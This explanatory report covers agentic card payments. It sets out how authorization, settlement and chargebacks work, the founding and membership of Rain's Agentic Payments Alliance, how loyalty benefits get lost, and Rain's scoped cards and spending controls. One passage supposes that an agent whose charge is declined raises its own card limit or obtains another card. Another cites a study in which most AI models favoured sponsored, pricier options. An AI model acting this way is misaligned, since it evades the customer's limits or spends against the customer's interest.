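# The Agentic Payments Alliance of Rain, Visa and Mastercard

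## How a card payment is authorized and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions for a person or a business. Some agents now search for a flight or a pair of shoes, choose one and pay for it. When an agent starts a payment on someone's behalf, the payments industry calls it an agentic payment. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent*, published in May 2026, estimates that purchases made through agents account for about 0.4% of global e-commerce by number and 0.2% by value. It also cites a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, in which 9% were open to an agent buying on its own within limits they had set.

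Visa and Mastercard want AI agents to pay by card, using a system that banks built for people. In August 2026 the stablecoin payments company Rain (2026) announced the Agentic Payments Alliance, a coalition to work on common ways of doing this. Its difficulties begin with how an ordinary card payment works.

### One purchase, from customer to issuer

Suppose a customer buys a $120 train ticket on a railway's website. The customer enters a card number, expiry date and security code, and clicks "buy". The railway, which is the merchant, sends these details and the amount to its acquirer, the bank or processor that handles its card payments. The acquirer forwards the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which routes it to the issuer, the bank or licensed firm that provides the customer's card. The issuer approves or declines the charge, a decision called authorization, and sends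 its answer back along the same route.

The network connects the acquirer and the issuer and does not deal directly with merchants or cardholders. Herbst-Murphy (2013), in *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*, reports that Mastercard neither signs contracts with merchants nor issues cards. Acquirers recruit merchants and answer to the network for them, and issuers do the same for cardholders. This arrangement has no role for an agent, which is why Mastercard now describes agents as a kind of fifth party, according to The Paypers' *[MPE 2026] Strategic talks*.

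The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the account is open and in good standing, and that it has enough money or credit. It also looks for signs of fraud, and it has only seconds to do all this. Lithic's *Auth Stream Access (ASA)* shows what it has to go on. Lithic runs card programs for other businesses and lets them make the decision themselves, provided they answer within six seconds. For each charge Lithic passes on:

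- the amount and currency
- the merchant's name, location and identification number, and a category code for its type of business
- how the merchant captured the card details
- the billing address, if the merchant sent it for checking
- a fraud-risk score from the network, between 0 and 999
- the result of any 3-D Secure check, in which the issuer confirms the cardholder's identity during an online checkout, for instance with a code sent to a phone

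*The Authorization object*, part of the payment company Stripe's technical documentation, has a sample record of such a decision for a $3.82 charge at a software shop in San Francisco. The charge failed because the security code was wrong, although the expiry date was right. The record format has fields for fuel and vehicle fleets, but none for a shopping basket or travel dates.

### Authorization, settlement and dispute

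When an issuer approves a payment, it places a hold on the amount but doesn't transfer any money. The merchant then has to claim the amount. Most approvals last five to ten days, according to Stripe's *Card authorization explained*. Merchants typically send their approved charges to the acquirer in a batch at least once a day. The network sorts the charges by issuer, sends each issuer the details to match against its earlier approvals, and calculates what each bank owes or should receive. This exchange of information is called clearing. Settlement is the transfer of money between the banks.

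Settlement often takes a day or more. Card payments to US government agencies settle by 2 p.m. the following day, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *How CAS Works*. The Paypers reports that Mastercard plans to clear charges instantly, in parallel with authorization, and to settle on weekends too. That would leave less time to cancel a mistaken order before the money moves.

Under the Mastercard rules that Herbst-Murphy describes, an issuer must honor a charge that it has approved and that the merchant's side has submitted on time. A customer who notices a mistake an hour after the purchase therefore can't have the approval withdrawn, but can ask the merchant for a refund or open a dispute with the issuer. If the dispute succeeds, the issuer reverses the payment in a chargeback. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, the merchant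 bears the loss in practice. A merchant with too many chargebacks also risks penalties or the loss of its acquirer. The grounds for getting money back depend partly on whether the card is credit or debit.

### Payment tokens, identity checks and stablecoins

A payment token is a substitute for a card number. For purchases by agents, Visa and Mastercard create a new 16-digit number linked to the customer's card and give it to the agent, according to PYMNTS's *Visa, Mastercard, PayPal Fuel Agentic AI Commerce Boom*. A token can be restricted to one merchant or one device, so a stolen one is of little use. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* reports that Visa can also bind a token to a particular agent and attach spending controls to it.

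Know Your Customer (KYC) checks are the identity checks that a bank makes on its customers. Before opening an account, the bank establishes who the person is, typically from a name, an address, a date of birth and an identity document. It then monitors the account for unusual activity. Nobody repeats the full check when the customer buys a train ticket, because the card already links the purchase to someone the bank has identified. Carr (2026), Rain's chief compliance officer, writes in *Know Your Agent* that most compliance teams can name their customer instantly but probably could not say which agent is acting for that customer or what the customer has authorized it to do.

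A stablecoin is a digital token on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Its issuer aims to hold its value fixed, usually at one US dollar. A stablecoin payment changes the ledger directly, so authorization, clearing and settlement can happen at once instead of in separate steps as they do with cards, according to *What Happens Between Tapping Your Card and the Merchant Getting Paid?* by Plasma, a company that sells stablecoin technology. Stablecoins can also back an ordinary card. Sponge, a customer of Rain, issues virtual cards against its users' stablecoin balances, and these work online wherever merchants accept Visa, according to The Paypers' *Rain launches Agent Control Layer for agentic payments*.

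### A $300 trip and four ways it can go wrong

A customer might tell an agent to book a hotel room and train tickets for fixed dates, spend no more than $300 in total, and pay by card. Giving an agent this limited power to spend is called delegation, and the customer's request, including its limits, is called the intent. EMVCo, which writes technical specifications for card payments, notes that a customer who has set limits in advance may not be present when the agent pays.

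The purchase can fail in at least four ways:

1. The agent makes a single charge above $300.
2. The agent pays $200 for the room and $150 for the tickets. Each charge is under the limit, but together they come to $350.
3. The agent books a room at the right price for the wrong dates.
4. The agent pays $250 to an impostor's website that imitates the hotel's.

With an ordinary card, a $340 charge goes through as long as the account has the money and nothing looks suspicious. The $300 limit exists only in the customer's instructions to the agent. This is the easiest failure to prevent, because every authorization request contains the amount and an issuer that knew the limit would only have to compare the two.

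The charges of $200 and $150 are harder to catch because someone has to keep a running total, though issuers can do this. The card in Stripe's sample record has a limit of $500 a day, and Lithic lets a card program decline a charge that exceeds a "velocity" limit, a cap on spending or on the number of purchases over a period. But if the agent books the room on Monday and the tickets on Tuesday, a limit of $300 a day stops neither charge. A limit over the whole life of the card would stop the second one if the customer uses the card only for this trip. And if the agent pays with two cards from different banks, neither bank has the total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a similar case in which an agent makes several purchases of about $70. The fourth could break a monthly limit even though the card is still valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong.

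If the room is booked for the wrong dates, the issuer still receives an acceptable amount, the name of a real hotel and the category code for hotels. It may also receive the booked dates. According to *Lodging data*, a guide from the payment processor Worldpay, hotels can include the check-in date and length of stay in the authorization request, the later settlement request or both, and may pay lower card fees if they do. Even with the booked dates, the issuer can spot the error only if it also knows which dates the customer wanted, and an ordinary card message does not include those.

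An impostor is hard for the issuer to detect, mainly because the issuer does not know which hotel the agent was trying to pay. If the fraudsters have opened an account with an acquirer as a travel business, their request will have a plausible name, the expected category code and an amount within the budget. The network's risk score may or may not flag it. Location data is a weak check because, as Lithic warns, some online merchants put a web address or phone number in the city field.

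### What the authorization message leaves open

Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* lists what merchants need to find out about such a purchase: whether the visitor is a legitimate agent or a malicious bot, whether the customer authorized it to buy, and whether it followed the customer's instructions. The issuer lacks the same information.

Lithic's *New Transaction Initiator Field Available in ASA* (2025) announced a field that identifies who started a transaction, but the field has no value for an AI agent. Its three possible values are the cardholder, the merchant (as with a recurring subscription) and unknown. Lithic's *About Authorization Intelligence* lists the same three for use in authorization rules. An agent that types the customer's card number into a checkout page would presumably count as the cardholder. EMVCo said in 2026 only that it may consider a marker for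 agent-initiated transactions that all card companies could read.

The networks' own agent programs already identify agents. Mastercard reports that when an agent bought cinema tickets in Australia with a Commonwealth Bank debit card, under its Agent Pay program, the issuer, the acquirer and the merchant could all see that an agent had made the purchase. Companies that request tokens for agents register with Visa under a separate type, "AI_AGENT". Ordinary payment messages are also gaining detail. Marqeta's *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), a card-issuing company's list of upcoming network changes, includes a Mastercard requirement for November 2026 that issuers receive data giving a clearer view of third parties in token payments. Marqeta's summary of the requirement does not mention AI agents. So the information gap is widest when an agent uses a plain card number at a merchant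 outside these programs.

Even if an issuer knew that an agent had made a purchase, it would not know whether the customer had allowed it. According to Mastercard's May report, card payments are built on the assumption that valid card details and normal-looking behavior are good evidence of a legitimate purchase. But an agent with valid details can exceed its permission, or keep using the details after the customer has withdrawn that permission. The issuer can ask the cardholder to confirm a doubtful charge. That works if the cardholder is available, but a customer who has to approve each purchase has delegated much less to the agent.

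The last unknown is whether the purchase is what the customer wanted, and even a complete copy of the instructions may not settle that. Goodwin's briefing gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every condition the traveler set but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler could argue that a usable connection was an unstated condition. Wrong hotel dates are easier to catch, because the customer stated the dates and a computer could compare them with the booking. But an issuer couldn't be expected to judge the flight connection in the few seconds it has. Gandhi of Lithic concludes in PYMNTS's *Lithic Says Everything Payments Assumes About Shopping Is About to Break* that more of the control has to be in place before the transaction if agents are to act on their own.

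### Why a legitimate agent can look like a thief

Existing systems can also make the opposite mistake and block an agent that is doing what its customer asked, because fraud controls look for patterns that thieves tend to leave. Carr calls rapid transactions and simultaneous purchases from many internet addresses classic indicators of illicit activity. Thieves need to use stolen card numbers before the issuers cancel the cards, and a script can place orders much faster than a person can. Spreading those orders over many addresses makes it harder for a merchant to block them all.

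Carr adds that both are inherent to how agents operate. An agent usually runs on a company's servers, so its orders may come from an address thousands of miles from the customer. It can fill in a checkout form in moments and deal with several merchants at once. A merchant's website may therefore block it as a bot before any card request is made. If a request does reach the issuer, a velocity limit may stop it. When an agent correctly buys a room and tickets within ten seconds through two different servers, a fraud rule could block one of the bookings, but it would not flag a room booked for the wrong dates at an ordinary pace.

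Relaxing the rules for anything that behaves like an agent would also let in thieves' scripts, which behave the same way. Rain is adapting its monitoring to tell the two apart, but Carr expects some fraud to get through and the potential losses to be much higher when it does.

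## What the alliance is and what it has promised

Rain announced the Agentic Payments Alliance on 18 August 2026 with 26 founding members, including Visa, Mastercard, the payment processor Fiserv and the stablecoin issuer Circle. Rain said the industry had yet to work out how an agent gets permission to pay, how companies catch fraud, and how a customer's loyalty points and rewards carry over when an agent does the buying. It said it was worried that each company would settle these questions separately for its own products.

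The first two gaps are familiar from the $300 trip. The loyalty gap is easier to miss, because the agent may book the right room within the budget without getting the customer a member discount or the points for the stay.

### The planned work

Rain expects the alliance's early work to include shared research and frameworks, tests of emerging standards for agent identity and authorization, and advocacy on regulation. American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* describes a more ambitious project, in which the firms hope to standardize the protocols and internal systems behind agentic commerce.

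Rain did not promise that the alliance would issue its own standard. A payment standard specifies which data companies send, in what format, and what the receiver must do with them, so that a bank can process a request from an agent it has never dealt with. Testing other people's standards is also useful, because a card issuer, a processor and a fraud-detection company could run the same purchase through a draft and find out where it fails. But whoever wrote the draft would still decide whether to fix it. The "frameworks" might become something more binding, though Rain hasn't described what one would contain.

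The plan covers the three gaps unevenly. Tests of authorization standards could address the $340 charge, and perhaps the wrong hotel dates if a standard covers dates. Tests of agent identity could help an issuer recognize a legitimate agent, but they would not expose the impostor's website, because in that case the merchant is fake. The plan includes no tests for loyalty, which would have to fall under the general promise of research.

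### Governance and record so far

According to Rain, the founding members run the alliance collectively and no single company owns it. They are to write its charter and define its mission together, so 26 companies joined before either existed. A charter would normally settle how members vote, who pays, whether outsiders can read drafts and who owns the patents on joint work. Voting matters because the group includes both Visa and several small startups. If each company had one vote, the startups could outvote the card networks on rules that would work only if the networks adopted them. The startups would have little reason to attend, however, if votes were weighted by company size.

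American Banker calls Rain a facilitator and reported in August that the alliance was recruiting more members for the months ahead. Organizations that want to join can email Rain.

By early December 2026, more than three months after the launch, there was no public sign of a charter, a new member, a research paper or a test result. The members may be working in private, and standards groups often need years to produce a first specification. For now, outsiders have little to judge the alliance by except its announcement and list of founders.

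### The 26 founders and who is missing

Rain lists the founders alphabetically and does not describe them. By main business they sort roughly as follows:

| Main business | Founders |
|---|---|
| Card networks | Mastercard, Visa |
| Payment processing for merchants | Coinflow, Evertec, Fiserv, Shift4, Yuno |
| Card issuing and card credentials | Basis Theory, Episode Six, Lithic, PayOS, Rain |
| Wallets and custody of digital assets | Crossmint, Fireblocks, Turnkey |
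| Blockchains | Avalanche, delta Network, Monad, Rialo by Subzero Labs, Solana |
| Stablecoins and crypto trading | Circle, Uniswap Labs |
| Fraud detection and compliance | Chainalysis, Sardine |
| Remittances | Remitly |
| Unclear (several companies share the name) | Kala |

Some founders would fit in more than one row. Coinflow, for example, uses stablecoins to process merchants' payments. About half of the founders work mainly with stablecoins or other blockchain technology, a far larger share than in the payments industry as a whole. This reflects Rain's partners and customers.

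The list has no large bank, retailer, hotel group, airline, AI laboratory or consumer organization. Of the parties to the $300 trip, the alliance therefore includes the card networks and some of the processors, but not the developers of the leading AI models, the hotel operator or anyone representing the customer. Visa and Mastercard can partly make up for these absences through their rules for issuers and acquirers, but they have no similar power over AI laboratories.

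Many of the missing companies are working on agentic commerce elsewhere. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open specification for how agents search a store's catalog, fill a cart and check out. In a presentation on UCP, Handa (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Target, Booking.com, Hilton and Marriott among its supporters, and counts more than 112 contributors since January. The Agentic AI Foundation, which supports open-source software for agents, has 247 member organizations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*. Visa and the bank Wells Fargo are among them.

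The card networks also make deals outside the alliance. Mastercard has formed a broad partnership with OpenAI, which its chief executive, Michael Miebach, discussed when the company reported its earnings, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026). Mastercard doesn't need the alliance to reach a leading AI laboratory, so a small founding member such as Episode Six probably has more to gain from it.

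### Rain's business

Rain supplies the technology behind other companies' cards. One example is neobanks, which operate mainly through apps and want to let customers settle card charges with their crypto deposits instead of dollars (Weiss, 2026, *Stablecoin startup Rain is worth $1.95 billion and plans to issue cards*). Western Union also has a stablecoin card that runs on Rain.

Rain earns a percentage of the card fees that merchants pay, and its corporate customers also pay a subscription, Fortune (2025) reported. Its co-founder and chief executive, Farooq Malik, declined at the time to disclose revenue or usage. Rain has also given differing counts of its customers, claiming more than 200 organizations in March 2026 but only "more than 100" when it launched the alliance in August. Sacra's *Rain*, a profile of the company, records a $250 million funding round in January 2026, which brought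 its total funding to more than $338 million.

Rain is a principal member of both Visa and Mastercard, so it can issue cards on either network without another member's sponsorship. Until May 2026 it issued only Visa cards. Malik told Weiss that many large companies have multi-year agreements with one network and can't renegotiate them midway. Adding Mastercard let Rain sell to companies already tied to that network. Rain and Mastercard are also exploring whether Rain can settle its card payments with the network in stablecoins.

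The other deals of 2026 widened what Rain can do and where:

- On 12 August, six days before the launch of the alliance, Rain bought Ansa, which builds prepaid wallets for brands. Malik, Yoo-Naut and Goldberg (2026), in *Behind the buy*, compare these to the Starbucks app, in which customers hold well over a billion dollars.
- On 5 October it announced an application to set up a national trust bank in the United States, according to PYMNTS's *Rain Seeks OCC’s Approval to Create National Trust Bank* (2026). Banks of this type usually hold and manage assets for customers and don't make ordinary loans.
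- On 10 November it launched Agent Vaults. Rain (2026) describes them as a single integration through which its partners can offer agents' payments, both incoming and outgoing, with controls built in.
- On 1 December it announced the purchase of Dipocket, a licensed European e-money institution, as reported in PYMNTS's *Rain Brings Cards to 100-Plus Countries With Dipocket Deal* (2026).

Ansa's founder, Sophia Goldberg, became Rain's head of payments and spoke for the alliance to American Banker. She said that clients and partners kept raising the same questions about protocols and risks in separate conversations, and that Rain was trying to be "the unifying force" in some of them. At Ansa, her team built balances with rules about who can spend them, where, how much and until when. Malik and colleagues point out that an agent's budget needs the same rules, and say that Goldberg will help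 to shape Rain's products for agents. Goldberg therefore speaks for the alliance while also developing products that its work could affect.

### What Rain gains as convener

Malik defends the alliance on the grounds that "no single company should get to decide how agents transact on someone's behalf." Malik argues that the decision has to come from the platforms that build payment systems, the regulators that set the rules and the innovators closest to how people use agents. No regulator is a founding member, and merchants and consumers are absent from both Malik's list and the membership.

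Rain has commercial reasons to want common rules. If agents pay by card, Rain can earn a share of the fees. If Visa and Mastercard ask for the same data about an agent, Rain can build one system for both instead of two. Convening the group also lets Rain, a company worth $1.95 billion, work directly with two of the largest card networks and learn early what they will accept. Stripe, which owns Rain's competitor Bridge, is not a founding member. Bridge also issues stablecoin-backed cards and expanded its own partnership with Visa in March.

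Several founders already do business with Rain, including Visa, Mastercard, Lithic, with which Rain announced a partnership in 2025, and Avalanche, whose card runs on Rain's platform. These ties don't contradict Malik's statement. Rain could hardly dictate terms to Visa or Mastercard, because its card business depends on them. But Rain chose the timing, made the announcement and handles the applications, so its influence will be greatest before the members agree on a charter.

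Rain also offers the founders early access to its Agentic Startup Program, an accelerator for young companies whose agents need to make payments. Under the terms in Rain's *Give your agents a way to spend*, each group of five startups spends ten weeks building on Rain's cards and accounts, with regular advice from Rain's staff. Each startup gets $5,000 in credit, which it can use only to spend through Rain's cards or to cover the costs of its Rain accounts. In return, it shares transaction data and what it learns from the integration. Afterwards it pays Rain's standard prices, and the strongest startups become reference customers and help write case studies.

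This is a sensible way to find customers, and it could produce useful evidence about how agents behave when they spend real money. The program favors agents that handle purchasing, procurement and travel expenses, which would run into the same problems as the $300 trip. But the transaction data go to Rain, which promises only to aggregate any findings it shares outside the startup's team. The terms don't entitle alliance members to see the data.

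The members were to meet the first five startups at a demo day. That group's program ran from August to October 2026, and a second group was due to start in November. By early December, Rain had not publicly named the startups or said that the demo day had taken place, though a members-only event could have been held without an announcement.

### How points and discounts go missing

Suppose the customer planning the $300 trip belongs to the hotel group's loyalty program and has a credit card that pays 3% back on travel. The customer could get hotel points, a member price and a card reward. The hotel can award points only if it knows about the membership, and it can offer the member price only if it knows before setting the final price. The card issuer only has to see the charge on its card to pay the reward.

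An agent can easily lose the hotel's benefits by checking out as a guest. UCP's *Identity Linking Capability* defines three levels of access to a store:

1. Anyone can browse the public catalog.
2. A platform that identifies itself to the store can fill a cart and check out as a guest.
3. A platform that also holds a digital pass from the customer can use saved addresses, order history and personalized prices.

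The store issues the pass after the customer logs in and approves the link. The agent's platform then presents the pass with each request and never needs the customer's password. Stores don't have to offer this, but Google's *Identity linking*, a guide for merchants, requires stores without it to support guest checkout. A guest purchase goes through without the membership, and the customer may not notice until the points fail to appear.

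Fisher, in *We Built OAuth Identity Linking Into Our AI Agent Commerce Playground*, describes 180 test sessions in which agents using 11 AI models shopped at 20 live stores. The agents could find products, build carts and reach checkout, but every session was anonymous, so the agents couldn't get loyalty prices. Fisher's team ran these tests before it added account linking to its own tool. The tests don't show how often agents shop anonymously for real customers.

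An agent that supplies the membership number can still lose the points by booking through an online travel agency. Marriott, Hilton and Hyatt award no points or credit toward elite status for stays booked through agencies such as Expedia, according to IA Collaborative's *How does loyalty programs work with Agents do the booking*. Delta does award miles for tickets bought through an agency, and a traveler can claim them later if the membership number was missing. An agent told only to find the cheapest room might follow its instructions by using a travel agency to save $5, but lose points worth more than that.

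Missing information can also lead an agent to choose the wrong store. Total Retail's *Your Loyalty and Agentic Commerce Programs Are Running Independently* describes a hypothetical agent that finds the same product for $95 at one retailer and $100 at another. If the agent chooses the first without knowing that the customer has a $10 member discount at the second, the customer pays $5 more than necessary.

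Customers can lose card rewards for a different reason. If the agent pays with a token linked to the customer's usual credit card, the purchase is charged to the same account and should normally still earn the 3%. If the agent pays with a new virtual card from another issuer, the purchase earns nothing on the usual card. The new card may have its own rewards, but the customer might not have chosen it for them.

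The agent's maker could also end up with a benefit meant for the customer. *Marriott Plans To Reward AI Travel Agents*, from the travel blog View from the Wing, discusses Marriott's idea of "rewards for agents". In the best case, a member connects a loyalty account, the AI books directly with Marriott, and the member gets points and status as usual. In another, the AI company earns a commission for steering the booking. The post cites a study in which 18 of 23 AI models, when told that a more expensive option was sponsored, chose it more than half the time. With a commission, the customer could therefore miss out on points and also pay a higher price.

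### Carrying loyalty with the agent

UCP already addresses part of this problem in detail. Its *Loyalty Extension*, in a version dated 25 August 2026, lets an agent's platform tell a store that the customer belongs to the store's loyalty program. The store treats this as an unproven claim. It may show the member price provisionally, but has to resolve the claim before checkout is complete. It can also forecast how many points the purchase would earn. If a store has both a free rewards club and a co-branded credit card, the specification treats them as separate memberships, since a customer can have one without the other.

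An unconfirmed discount can push a purchase over the customer's spending limit. If the room costs $190 at the member price and the tickets cost $110, the trip comes to exactly the $300 limit. If the hotel can't verify the membership, the room goes back to $200 and the trip costs $310. UCP requires the store to report the failed claim, after which the platform may drop the claim and continue without the discount. An agent that did this automatically would exceed the limit unless it checked the total again.

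The specification doesn't cover spending points, which it leaves to the payment method or a future addition. Google's AI Mode has the same gap. It can show what a stay or flight costs in points at companies including Hilton and American Airlines, but customers have to follow a link to the partner's site to redeem points, according to Google's *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*. Some hotel groups have made separate arrangements. Hospitality Today's *What direct AI hotel distribution looks like* reports that Accor shows its member prices inside ChatGPT and that Marriott has negotiated directly with Google.

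Rain ties loyalty rewards to payment cards. In November 2025 it bought Uptop, which linked rewards to customers' existing cards, according to Rain's *Behind the buy* (2025). In June 2026 it launched Rewards, which lets any company with a card program on Rain add points under its own brand. Rain's *Introducing Rewards* explains how the program works. The company that runs the card program decides how many points each kind of purchase earns. After a payment settles, Rain creates the points on a blockchain, in the same system that holds the customer's other assets. The customer can then use them as credit on a card bill or to book hotels and flights in a travel portal. Merchants can also pay for bonus points to attract customers, according to Rain's *Rewards that make your card top of wallet*.

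Rain reports that Avalanche Card customers enrolled in Rewards spent about 25% more per day over 30 days than those who weren't, after accounting for earlier spending. Rain's *Launching a tokenized points program on your card stack* puts the increase at roughly $70 per cardholder per month. Rain does not say how many people took part or whether it assigned them at random. If customers chose to enroll, some may have enrolled because they already planned to spend more. The result also doesn't show whether customers still get their rewards when an agent makes the purchase.

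Customers would probably still earn points when an agent buys for them, as long as it pays with the enrolled card, because the points depend on a settled charge and not on who filled in the checkout form. Companies that run such programs might be less happy with agents at redemption, because an agent that tracked every balance would leave fewer points unused. Rain charges a company only when customers redeem points, and it lists "breakage", the points that customers never use, among the financial advantages.

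Rewards does not restore the hotel's own points or member price. Rain plans to let customers transfer points to airline and hotel programs, but a transfer would not make a hotel recognize a member whose agent checked out as a guest. The hotel would have to accept the customer's membership from the agent. Hilton and Marriott, which could do this, support UCP and have not joined the alliance.

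## Rain's cards with built-in spending limits

A scoped card is a virtual card that already has its spending limits when Rain issues it. For the $300 trip, the issuer therefore knows the limit and can enforce it. Rain designed these cards for other uses besides AI. Rain's *A closer look at scoped cards* suggests them for expense platforms, which could give staff cards that work only for travel or software, and for services that pay specific invoices.

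### From request to retirement

Customers get scoped cards through the apps of Rain's partners, such as Sponge, a startup that builds for autonomous agents and is backed by the accelerator Y Combinator. When Rain (2026) announced new controls for agents in June, Sponge's co-founder, Eric Zhang, said that Rain was the easiest way to issue cards, particularly for a company like Sponge, whose wallet holds mostly stablecoins.

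In an app like Sponge's, the $300 trip would go roughly as follows, going by the steps in Rain's *Virtual cards for agents & humans*:

1. The customer passes an identity check and converts dollars into stablecoins, which stay in a wallet inside the app.
2. The customer asks the agent to book the trip and sets the limits.
3. The agent sends Rain the details of the purchase.
4. Rain issues a card with those limits, which takes milliseconds.
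5. The agent enters the card number on the hotel's ordinary checkout page, and Rain approves or declines the charge.
6. Rain cancels the card after its intended use, so the agent never holds permanent card details.

docs.rs' *rain-sdk 1.2.0*, the documentation for an unofficial software kit, has more detail on the fourth step. The partner's software asks Rain to create a virtual card under a particular user, with a limit and a configuration. It then fetches the card number and security code in encrypted form.

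A card can stop working after a single purchase or once the agent has spent a one-time budget, or its budget can refresh at regular intervals. The trip requires a one-time budget because a single-purchase card would stop working after the agent paid for the room, before it could buy the train tickets.

### How stablecoins pay for the room

The hotel doesn't have to accept stablecoins or know that the customer holds any. Rain describes its product as a credit card backed by collateral, which means the customer's deposits secure every purchase. Rain declines any charge larger than the available deposits.

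Suppose the customer has $500 in stablecoins and the agent pays $200 for the room. Rain approves the charge, and the hotel gets its money through its acquirer, as it would for any card sale. According to Sacra, Rain advances the payment in ordinary currency while settling the purchase against the customer's stablecoins, which would leave $300. Rain now pays its debts to the card networks every day in stablecoins.

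The deposit therefore works as a crude spending limit. A customer who puts only $300 into the wallet can lose little more than that, even if the card is badly configured, but one who keeps $5,000 there depends on the card's limits.

### Controls for one agent and for a whole program

The controls that Rain announced in June are called the Agent Control Layer, and Rain released them as a beta version. Rain's *Introducing the Agent Control Layer* describes two levels for cards. Customers set limits for their own agents, and the partner sets limits across everyone who uses its app. For the $300 trip, the settings might look like this:

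| Control | Who sets it | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | Customer | $300, after which the card retires |
| Amount per purchase | Customer | $300 |
| Merchant category | Customer | Hotels and railways |
| Approved merchants | Customer | One named hotel and one railway |
| Frequency | Customer | Two purchases |
| Expiry | Customer | One week after issue |
| Active cards | Partner | One agent card per customer |
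| Total spending | Partner | A monthly cap across all customers |

Carr says Rain also sets two caps at the program level, one on the number of cards created per day and one on total agent spending per user. These caps are useful when one fault affects many agents at once. If a faulty update made every agent in an app book each room twice, most cards might stay within their own limits while the partner's total spending rose quickly. Rain also reviews how a partner's agents behave before it accepts the program.

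In June, Rain emphasized that it enforces these controls when it issues a card, but in November it wrote that it enforces them at authorization. Both can be true, because the limits have to exist before the agent shops, but Rain can check a charge against them only when the merchant sends one.

### Who can change the limits

A card's spending limit isn't necessarily permanent, because the unofficial software kit includes a command that changes a card's limit, status or configuration after the card is issued. For payments to vendors, Rain requires "explicit action by a human administrator" to make some changes. In its example, a business restricts an agent to approved vendors, a set schedule and a set amount, and only a person can change those terms. Rain hasn't publicly stated the same rule for cards.

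An agent whose payment for a $340 room is declined may look for a way around the problem, and the quickest ways are to raise the limit or get another card. An agent with only the card number can't raise the limit, but one that also has the partner's access key to Rain's systems might be able to do both. A partner can prevent this by keeping the key away from the agent and asking the customer to approve every increase. The cap on active cards also helps, because the agent requests the card in Rain's own sequence.

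### Approving or declining a charge

Rain keeps its technical reference behind a login, according to API Evangelist, a directory of software interfaces, so outsiders can't see the exact order of its checks. The controls it has described imply something like this:

1. Is the card active and unexpired?
2. Are the merchant and its category on the approved lists?
3. Is the amount within the limit for one purchase?
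4. Does the charge fit within the remaining budget and the permitted number of purchases?
5. Does it fit within the partner's caps?
6. Do the customer's deposits cover it?
7. Does it pass the fraud checks?

If any answer is no, Rain declines the charge. The order affects only the reason it gives.

If the agent uses the card with a total budget of $300 to book a room for $180 and tickets for $110, both charges pass and $10 remains. If it instead attempts a single charge of $340, the charge fails at the third check, and the agent still has the full $300 and can look for a cheaper room.

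Rain approves the $200 hotel room, which leaves $100, and then declines the $150 tickets at the fourth check, even if the agent tries to buy them days later. The customer hasn't overspent but has a hotel room and no way to get there. The agent could have avoided this by pricing both items before paying for either, but a spending limit can't make it do that.

A running total can also fail to stop purchases made in quick succession. Stripe's *Spending controls* says a purchase may take up to 30 seconds to count toward a limit. An agent that buys the room and the tickets within ten seconds might therefore get both charges approved even if together they exceed the card's limit. Rain has not said publicly whether its totals have a similar delay. Depositing exactly $300 would be a useful second safeguard, provided Rain updates the balance faster than the running total.

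The amount can also grow after approval, so even a card that works as intended can end up slightly over $300. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide for businesses that give agents cards, describes a charge that a merchant authorized at $75 and settled at $92. A hotel could similarly add a minibar bill. The guide suggests having software compare the two amounts and dispute the difference.

### Wrong hotel, wrong dates

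The impostor's website charges $250, which is within the budget. Restricting the card to hotels and railways doesn't block the payment if the fraudsters have registered as a hotel. A list of approved merchants blocks it if the list identifies the real hotel by, for example, its merchant identification number rather than a name the fraudsters can copy.

The list protects the customer only if it comes from the customer or from a directory that the agent can't edit. In Rain's sequence, the agent sends the purchase details before Rain issues the card. If the agent has already mistaken the impostor for the hotel, it may ask for a card that works only at the impostor's business. Rain would then approve the charge because the merchant matched the list.

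A strict list also has drawbacks. A customer who wants the agent to find a hotel can't name one in advance. Even when the customer names a hotel, a legitimate booking may fail because a travel agency takes the payment instead of the hotel. Limiting the card to a few large hotel groups would be a compromise, but it would exclude most independent hotels.

None of the seven checks detects a room booked for the wrong dates, because the price, hotel and category can all be correct. Expiry only limits when the agent can pay, so an agent can use a card that expires on Friday to book a room for any night next year. Rain's *Agentic payments controlled by you* advertises cards scoped to "specific merchants, amounts, and tasks", but the controls Rain has listed include no field for travel dates or any other description of what the customer wanted. The partner's app could compare the dates in the hotel's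 booking form with the customer's request before releasing the card number, but Rain's approval wouldn't depend on that check.

### The same budget on two cards

The $300 limit caps the customer's total spending only if all of it goes through one card. Suppose the agent also has a card from the customer's bank, with its own $300 limit. It pays $200 for the room with the Rain card and $150 for the tickets with the bank's card. Each issuer counts only the spending on its own card, so both approve, and the customer has spent $350. The agent could spend up to $600 without either issuer declining a payment.

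Spending across two cards is easier to limit when both come from the same issuer. Lithic's *Velocity Limit Rules* lets a card program apply a limit to each card separately or to the combined spending on all of an account's cards. Rain's cap on total agent spending per user should have a similar effect to the combined limit, if the partner sets it low enough. Without such a cap, if a partner issued a new single-purchase card with a $300 limit for each booking, an agent could spend more than $300 in total even though all the cards came from one issuer.

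The customer could divide the budget in advance, but only by guessing the prices. A split of $150 and $150 would block a $180 room even though the whole trip costs $290. EMVCo has proposed an alternative, a budget record that both issuers can consult.

### Agent Vaults

The Agent Control Layer limited what agents could do with a customer's money. Agent Vaults, which Rain launched in November, also hold the money. A vault is an account inside a partner's app that an agent can use to make and receive payments. The customer can fund it by bank transfer, card or stablecoins, and the balance can be in stablecoins or ordinary money. Sacra reports that the cash is in accounts at federally insured US banks, which Rain hasn't named.

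The larger change is that people, businesses and other agents can pay an agent directly, for example for work it has done. This makes the deposit less reliable as a spending limit. If the customer puts $300 into the vault and another agent pays in $50, the agent has enough for both the $200 room and the $150 tickets. A $300 budget on the card would still stop the second charge, because the budget doesn't grow when money comes in.

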